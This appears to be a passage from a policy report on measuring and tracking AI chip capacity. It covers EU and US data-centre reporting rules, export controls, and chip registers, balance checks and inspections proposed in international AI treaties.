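| Equipment | Number of AI chips | Capacity |
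|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers only | 0 | 0 H100e |
| A100s | about 920 | about 290 H100e |
| H100s | about 530 | about 530 H100e |
| GB200s | about 370 | about 930 H100e |

Given the site's age and owner, the first row may well be the most accurate, but the power figure can't confirm this because it is the same in every row. Annual energy consumption can't confirm it either, because it depends on how heavily the equipment is used as well as on the type of equipment.

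The equipment indicators cover server and storage capacity in general and do not list chip models. According to EUDCA, the European data-centre industry association, operators have to report them only for equipment installed after the regulation took effect on 6 June 2024. When an operator replaces an older, exempt server, the new server's full capacity therefore appears in the figures as an addition.

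The reports don't identify the developer using the chips. Verizon's site is a colocation data centre, where customers install and run their own equipment. The regulation allows the operator of such a site to collect its customers' figures anonymously. A customer may also be a cloud company that rents its machines to a developer, so the developer could have no direct contract with the company that files the report.

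### Gaps in the first reports

In the first round of EU reporting, operators could leave out some indicators for technical reasons if they explained why. In the first two rounds, colocation operators that couldn't get enough equipment data from their customers could report on part of the site and estimate the share of floor area covered. The early equipment figures are therefore incomplete even for sites that followed the rules.

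Changes in compliance can also look like changes in capacity. If sites with 50% of a country's installed power reported in one round and sites with 70% reported in the next, the reported total would rise by 40% even if no operator had installed anything. The *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a study of EU data centres, gives results by member state. Comparing such totals between rounds requires either a steady compliance rate or the same list of sites in both rounds.

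### Public access and the 2026 draft

The Commission and the member state concerned can see each site's report, but must keep it confidential. They publish only totals for each country and for the EU. The directive separately requires member states to make operators publish information about their own data centres, except where the law protects trade secrets. EUDCA notes the tension between this requirement and the confidentiality rule. The public can find figures for some individual sites in filings such as Verizon's.

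A draft revision of March 2026 would give each data centre a public label. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the label would show the site's name, operator, location, opening date, energy and water ratings, and size category. A size category is less useful than a power figure for tracking capacity, because a site can grow a great deal without changing category.

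Under the draft, sites that had not yet opened would also carry the word "DESIGN" in place of an opening date, and analysts would have to exclude them from installed capacity. Operators would report on-site fossil-fuel generation separately even when it is not for backup, which would cover power supplies like the gas turbines at Colossus, and would say whether an outside body certifies their data. But the draft would remove the data-traffic indicators and give locations by region instead of municipality, and it would not add a count of AI chips. The 2024 regulation applies until an amendment takes effect.

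### One replacement under each scheme

Suppose a data centre swaps H100s for GB200s, as in the first section's example but at ten times the scale. Its IT power stays at 145 MW while its capacity rises from 100,000 to about 176,000 H100e. The table shows what a regulator would conclude, using the 8-bit measure for the American threshold.

| Scheme | Report before | Report after | Capacity the regulator would infer |
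|---|---|---|---|
| US order, if Commerce required regular updates | 100,000 H100e | 176,000 H100e | 176,000 H100e |
| US proposed rule, if the owner reports a new cluster | 100,000 H100e | new cluster of 176,000 H100e | 276,000 H100e |
| US proposed rule, if the owner considers it the same cluster | 100,000 H100e | no new activity | 100,000 H100e |
| EU regulation | 145 MW | 145 MW | no change |

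The US rows assume that the owner reports computing power accurately. Under the proposed rule, BIS's total would be either 57% too high or 43% too low. The owner could easily cause the lower total without hiding anything. If it replaced the chips in batches of 10,000 GB200s, each batch would be about half the threshold, and the owner could reasonably conclude that it had never acquired a new large cluster.

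Under the 16-bit measure, however, the original H100s would fall just below the threshold and never appear in BIS's records, while the GB200s would exceed it. BIS would have the correct total of 176,000 H100e but would think all of it was new.

The EU's figures might reflect the work. If the computer rooms stood empty for two months, the site's average installed power for the year would drop to about 121 MW, then return to 145 MW in the next report. But if the operator reported the site's maximum supported load instead, the figure would not drop. New cooling equipment might also improve the site's energy rating. The regulator could not learn from either change which chips the operator had removed or installed.

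### Other rules that touch on capacity

Some export rules can reveal compute capacity added abroad. A U.S. rule issued in January 2025 capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, providers could raise the caps by meeting security standards and agreeing to strict reporting. The Trump administration abandoned this approach later in 2025.

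The Commerce Department then drafted a replacement, with licence tiers based on planned computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that one tier covered shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s, or about 2,500 H100e. The government withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's 2026 summary still lists a final rule on exports of advanced AI chips as planned, so the policy could change again. Export licences record what a buyer receives or plans to install, but they don't cover chips that American developers use in the United States. Tracking retirements would also require buyers to keep reporting after delivery.

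Laws based on training compute don't make it possible to track how much capacity a developer adds or retires. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 30% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take a little over a year to reach the Act's threshold, and 100,000 would take about four days. A developer could report its training compute accurately without revealing how many chips it used or whether it still had them.

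### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies have reason to keep site-level figures private, because a competitor that knew how much power each data centre had could estimate a company's costs and see where it was expanding. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology industry association, asked for extra safeguards for some reported data and leniency on some indicators. It also wanted the Commission to clarify what colocation operators would be able to disclose, since their customers own much of the equipment.

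The EU chose to keep site reports confidential and publish totals. This protects companies well in a country with many data centres, but where there are only two large ones, each operator could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. A regulator can reduce this risk by combining small countries or withholding some totals, though this gives the public less information.

Reporting also raises a security concern, because a government file listing the location, size and protections of every large American cluster would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service or a saboteur. The file could be stolen even if it were kept confidential. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and invited comments on how to collect and store it. Satellite images and permits already reveal the locations of many of the largest sites, so the chip counts and security measures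 inside them would be more sensitive.

The reporting burden is a weak objection to the American proposal. BIS expected respondents to spend about 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if spread over 15 companies. Enough H100s to reach the threshold would have cost about $1.5 billion at 2023 prices. The burden matters more in Europe, where the threshold is low enough to include sites with a few hundred AI chips or none at all.

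DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) opposes performance standards as premature and supports a phased approach based on evidence. A separate chip report could also be phased in, starting with the largest sites. Their operators could file a year-end count of AI chips by model, along with the numbers removed and sold during the year. The confidentiality rules that already protect their power figures could cover these filings. National totals would then show retirements and net additions. The regulator would still need some inspections to check operators' counts, but no other government would need to verify the report, as it would for a chip register between states.

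## Chip declarations and registers in proposed international agreements

When governments that don't trust each other share a chip register, each needs a way to check what the others declare. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers regard superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs and monitors nearly all AI chips. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

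### The draft treaty of November 2025

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and requires approval for runs above 10²². To make these limits enforceable, it requires any cluster above 16 H100e to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

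The cluster limit applies to memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, so 17 A100s with 80 GB each would exceed the limit, although it would take 51 to exceed it on speed alone. The rule therefore covers many clusters of older, second-hand chips that a limit based only on H100e would not cover.

Under the draft treaty, each country would submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The register would list the location, model and number of the chips and how they are connected, with serial numbers where available. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. At the pace of late 2025, chip designers would sell about 4.5 million H100e in 90 days, so countries would also have to notify the treaty's technical body at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international. The technical body would have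 to approve each transfer, and inspectors could watch it.

Sets of chips at or below the limit could stay outside declared facilities. Countries would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice if someone bought enough of these chips to build a covered cluster.

Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips would count as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction. Nobody could destroy chips without oversight, and selling salvaged parts would require permission. These rules are meant to stop anyone from repairing a discarded chip and using it outside the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to encourage owners to hand them over.

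Under these rules, only certified destruction would count as a retirement, so the register would slightly overstate working capacity. If 2% of chips failed permanently each year and waited six months for destruction, about 1% of the registered stock would be broken at any time. For a treaty, this errs on the side of caution, but an analyst estimating a developer's usable compute would have to correct for it.

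### Registers in other proposals

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that seven include a register of chip locations. According to Ansari, the eighth also proposes a registry of chip supply. The proposals are not fully independent, since two come from MIRI.

The other MIRI proposal, Scher and Thiergart's survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), describes first establishing where the chips are on a given date and then making sure they stay under monitoring. Inspectors could do this with visits, counts and security cameras. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres because secret sites may be hard to find, several small sites can work together on one training run, and only a few companies make advanced chips.

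In *Part III*, the last of three reports on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a wider register that includes chip factories, manufacturing equipment and data centres. Inspectors would visit at random to check that registered owners still had their chips. Aarne and Petrie argue that a register would be unnecessary only if every chip were perfectly tamper-proof and could block any violation by itself, and if chips without the security hardware posed no concern. They don't expect these conditions to be met when governments first rely on the technology.

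Ansari considers physical inspections possible now and a chip registry achievable in the near term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Identifying chips reliably is harder. Each chip could be identified by small physical differences left by manufacturing, but Ansari notes that the security and feasibility of this method need more research.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments should preserve the option of restraining AI even if they don't want to use it yet. He says that tracking new chips is much easier than finding chips already sold, and that widespread untracked hardware might be impossible to recover. If the extrapolation from Epoch AI's data is right, cumulative sales doubled from 20 million to 40 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, so a census of existing chips would have been about twice as large at the end of that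 period as at the start. Preserving the sales and export records that chip makers and cloud companies already keep would be a cheap first step.

The table compares how the proposals treat thresholds and chips that leave their original owner.

| Proposal | Threshold | Broken or resold chips | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | clusters above 16 H100e | broken chips count until certified destruction; transfers need approval | small clusters are hard to find; better algorithms weaken the limits |
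| Aarne and Petrie | for governments to negotiate | failed devices go to a trusted facility for destruction; random checks on owners | perfect coverage is very difficult |
| Scher and Thiergart | no fixed figure; sites with about 5,000 chips may matter | monitoring to detect declared chips leaving a site | most technical methods need years of research |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | analysis applies to any threshold | presumption against transfers outside the monitored system | active concealment is poorly understood; legal barriers not assessed |
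| Barnett | follows the draft treaty's approach | smuggled chips may have no formal records | military sites may refuse inspection |
| Ansari | no single figure | records run from manufacture to destruction | the methods treaties need most are the least mature |

### Compiling the first register

Most chips would enter the register through their owners' declarations. Governments would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of these records instead of all of them, which would also protect some commercial information.

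Under the draft's appendix, authorities would be monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. By the appendix's estimate, finding clusters between 16 and 100 H100e would take two years, so the register due after 120 days would probably be incomplete. But most computing power is in large clusters, so the missing entries would account for a much smaller share of capacity than of sites.

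The number of sites matters because inspectors have to visit them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, monitors over 700 declared facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is roughly enough to power 100 H100s. Many contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to rule them out, so the draft would move small clusters into larger monitored facilities. Their owners could keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely.

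### The balance check

Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of material that a site's records say it should have with the amount they find. The same check works for chips:

unaccounted amount = opening stock + receipts − shipments − destruction − counted closing stock

This adds a physical count to the basic account from the first section. Receipts include new chips and chips from other owners. The table gives an invented example for a company that owns only H100s.

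| Entry | H100s |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 |
| Receipts | +40,000 |
| Shipments to other owners | −10,000 |
| Certified destruction | −5,000 |
| Stock on the books | 125,000 |
| Counted closing stock | 123,500 |
| Unaccounted for | 1,500 |

The books show net additions of 25,000 chips, and the count shows 23,500. The missing 1,500 are 1.2% of the recorded stock. The company may have made clerical errors, sent chips away for repair without recording it, or thrown out broken ones without a certificate. Someone may also have stolen the chips or moved them to a secret site. No one can tell from the balance which of these happened, but serial numbers would show which chips to look for and where each one was last recorded.

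An error of 1,500 H100s would be trivial in an estimate of world capacity, but it would be about 94 times the size of the largest cluster that anyone could run without monitoring under the draft treaty.

Whether it matters in other proposals depends on their thresholds, which Koopmanschap and Barten collected. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban training above 10²⁵ operations. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set the limit at 10²⁷ and would also limit cluster speed. The next table converts those speed limits into numbers of H100s at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, half as many chips would reach the limits.

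| Proposal | Banned training run | Time to reach it with 1,500 H100s | Cluster that needs monitoring or a licence | Banned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 8 days | above 16 H100s | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 78 days | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 21 years | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 21 years | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s |

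Someone could therefore use the missing chips to exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about a week, but could not realistically reach a limit of 10²⁷. A single cluster of all these chips would still need a licence under Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals.

Inspectors don't always need a full count to discover a shortage. They can choose chips at random from the register and ask to see them. If a share *m* of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is roughly:

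chance of detection = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 1,500 of a site's 125,000 chips are missing, checking a sample of 250 gives a 95% chance of detecting the shortage. But 17 missing chips would be enough for a covered cluster under the draft treaty, and detecting a shortage that small with the same confidence would require checking more than 20,000. The treaty's low threshold therefore makes inspections much more expensive, even at known sites.

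### How chips differ from nuclear material

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, much of which is in bulk form, such as powder or liquid. Inspectors have to measure bulk material, and small errors or residues in equipment can leave a gap between the recorded and measured amounts even when nobody has taken anything. Chips are separate objects, so a complete inventory by serial number should have no such gap.

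But a chip's appearance doesn't show whether it works or whether someone has tampered with it, so the count can be correct even if a broken chip has replaced a working one. Inspectors would have to check the chips' identity and function as well as their number. They would also need a separate balance for each model, because models differ in computing capacity. If the 1,500 missing chips were GB200s instead of H100s, they would amount to about 3,800 H100e.

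The amount of computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while the amount of nuclear material needed for a weapon changes slowly. A number of missing chips that inspectors could safely ignore today might therefore matter in three years. But chips become obsolete and eventually fail, whereas plutonium remains usable for far longer.

Chips can also change users without moving, so a register of locations would show no transfer if a foreign company rented a whole site. The draft deals with this by monitoring what registered chips do, which is a separate task from counting them.

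### Chips diverted to China

US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have brought in many anyway. Scher and colleagues estimate that likely 100,000 to 1 million H100s had been smuggled in by late 2025, though they don't show how they arrived at this range.

Smuggling moves chips between countries without changing the world total. Epoch AI bases its estimate of Chinese purchases from Nvidia mainly on reported sales of the chips made for that market, and doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips. In the version of its data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, large identified companies own 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, China has 1.12 million, and other owners have 3.36 million. They describe these as chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100 equivalents (H100e). If the smuggled H100s are all in the "other" group, China's total should be between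 1.2 and 2.1 million.

A worldwide balance of declared stocks against recorded sales would have trouble finding smuggled chips, because an inspector with only the totals couldn't distinguish them from broken chips that owners have discarded without a certificate. If every country declared all its chips except those smuggled into China, declared stocks would fall short of recorded sales by 100,000 to 1 million H100e. If 2% of the stock also failed permanently each year from 2022 to 2025, the discarded chips would add about 370,000 H100e to that gap.

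Public sales estimates are too rough for this check. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips was about 900,000 H100e below Nvidia's own figures in late 2025, a difference almost as large as the top of the smuggling range. The check would need the companies' records. Even these records may not name the final owner, because Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors. Investigators would have to trace each serial number through every company that handled the chip.

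The draft treaty would work better against future diversion, because the sender and receiver would both report each transfer. If a shipment never arrived, the sender's report would have no match, and inspectors could start looking for the chips within weeks instead of trying to reconstruct several years of sales.

### Undeclared chips

The balance check covers only registered chips. If a country hid 50,000 chips before its first declaration, they would never enter the opening stock, and the books could still balance every year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as thresholds drop.

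By one estimate, satellites can find most sites above about 10,000 H100e if nobody has tried to hide them, but detection becomes much less reliable at smaller sizes. This estimate rests on a single study, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The largest site it missed was 3.2 MW, so the study doesn't show where between those two sizes detection starts to fail. The 1,500 missing H100s in the example would need about 3 MW with cooling. A balance check could therefore reveal a shortage that a satellite search would probably miss, provided the chips had once been registered.

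Supporters of registers reply that satellites are only one source of evidence, and that sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies could also reveal hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sales records would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Aarne and Petrie expect that a census could reduce the unknown amount to a level comparable to other marginal sources of compute, such as gaming GPUs.

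That would probably be good enough for rules on the largest AI models, but not for the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock, so hidden chips would remain dangerous even though new chips will soon outnumber them. Ten thousand hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day.

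### Secrecy and enforcement

Armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Barnett notes that this is a problem even if the sites contain nothing forbidden, because the government still has to convince its rivals of that. The concerns about trade secrets and sabotage in domestic reporting apply here too.

The draft allows checks to vary by site, so a sensitive facility could have more automated monitoring and give inspectors less physical access. Arms control offers some precedent. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union confidentially exchanged the locations and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. But special treatment for military sites would weaken the register where other countries are most suspicious. The draft leaves the details to future negotiation.

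Enforcement depends heavily on the United States and China, which would form the initial Executive Council. The council approves short-notice inspections and decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly compensates by letting each continue its own intelligence gathering. If a country openly breaks the rules, the draft relies on diplomatic pressure and sanctions, followed by stronger action to disrupt the work.

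A complete register also wouldn't stop a country from leaving the agreement and keeping its chips. A declared cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the banned training limit in under three hours. Other governments might have little time to react, although the limit is deliberately low, so crossing it would not necessarily produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues answer that consolidated chips are easier to watch and disable. They considered destroying all existing chips, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild its infrastructure. They decided that the benefits of keeping chips for permitted uses outweighed the extra safety.

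### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms could make an accurate register less useful. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and Barnett cites estimates of the yearly factor from three to 60. The largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, needs two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. After one year of progress at the slowest rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about eight months, and after three years it could do so in 27 days. At the fastest rate, one year of progress would reduce the training time to 12 days.

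Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on more efficient training and letting the technical body lower the thresholds. Lower thresholds would bring many more small clusters into the register, and inspectors would have to find them. Research restrictions would require a separate system for checking what scientists work on, because counting chips can't reveal that.

Aarne and Petrie argue instead that efficiency gains also help those with the most chips, so the largest developers should stay ahead and could use their better models to defend against weaker ones. Rules could then change as the frontier advances instead of trying to hold a fixed limit forever. This is a reasonable argument for an agreement that manages the most powerful systems, but not for a treaty meant to stop anyone from reaching a particular capability, because that capability becomes easier to reach even if someone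 else is further ahead.

### Training pauses and limits on capacity

A pause in training is different from a limit on chips. If a treaty banned large training runs, developers could repurpose their chips to serve customers. The installed stock would not change, and training could resume as soon as the ban ended. The table compares the draft's main measures with stricter alternatives.

| Measure | Installed stock | Use of existing chips |
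|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | unchanged | other uses continue |
| Order to switch chips off | unchanged while they remain able to run | stops |
| Cap on new chips | grows more slowly, or stays flat | permitted uses continue |
| Halt to production | falls as chips fail or owners remove them | permitted uses continue |
| Certified destruction | falls immediately | ends for the destroyed chips |

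Under the draft, the power-off order would apply if inspectors couldn't verify what chips were doing. The Executive Council could also cap annual chip production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth.

Such a cap would be hard to set without a register that records the age of chips. If every chip lasted five years, the chips sold in 2022 would need replacing in 2027. By Epoch AI's estimates, replacements would rise from about 280,000 H100e that year to 1.3 million in 2028, about 5 million in 2029 and over 13 million in 2030, as the much larger purchases of 2023 to 2025 reached the same age. A cap that only kept the total stock constant would therefore have to increase almost 50-fold in three years. If the Council instead fixed the cap at the 2030 level from the start, the stock could grow rapidly for the rest of the decade.

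If the cap counted chips, an owner with enough electricity could replace 10,000 H100s with 10,000 GB200s and have about 25,000 H100e. The draft's restrictions on research into faster chips wouldn't prevent this, because factories could still make existing models. A cap measured in H100e would prevent it, but to enforce that cap, the register would need each chip's model as well as its serial number.
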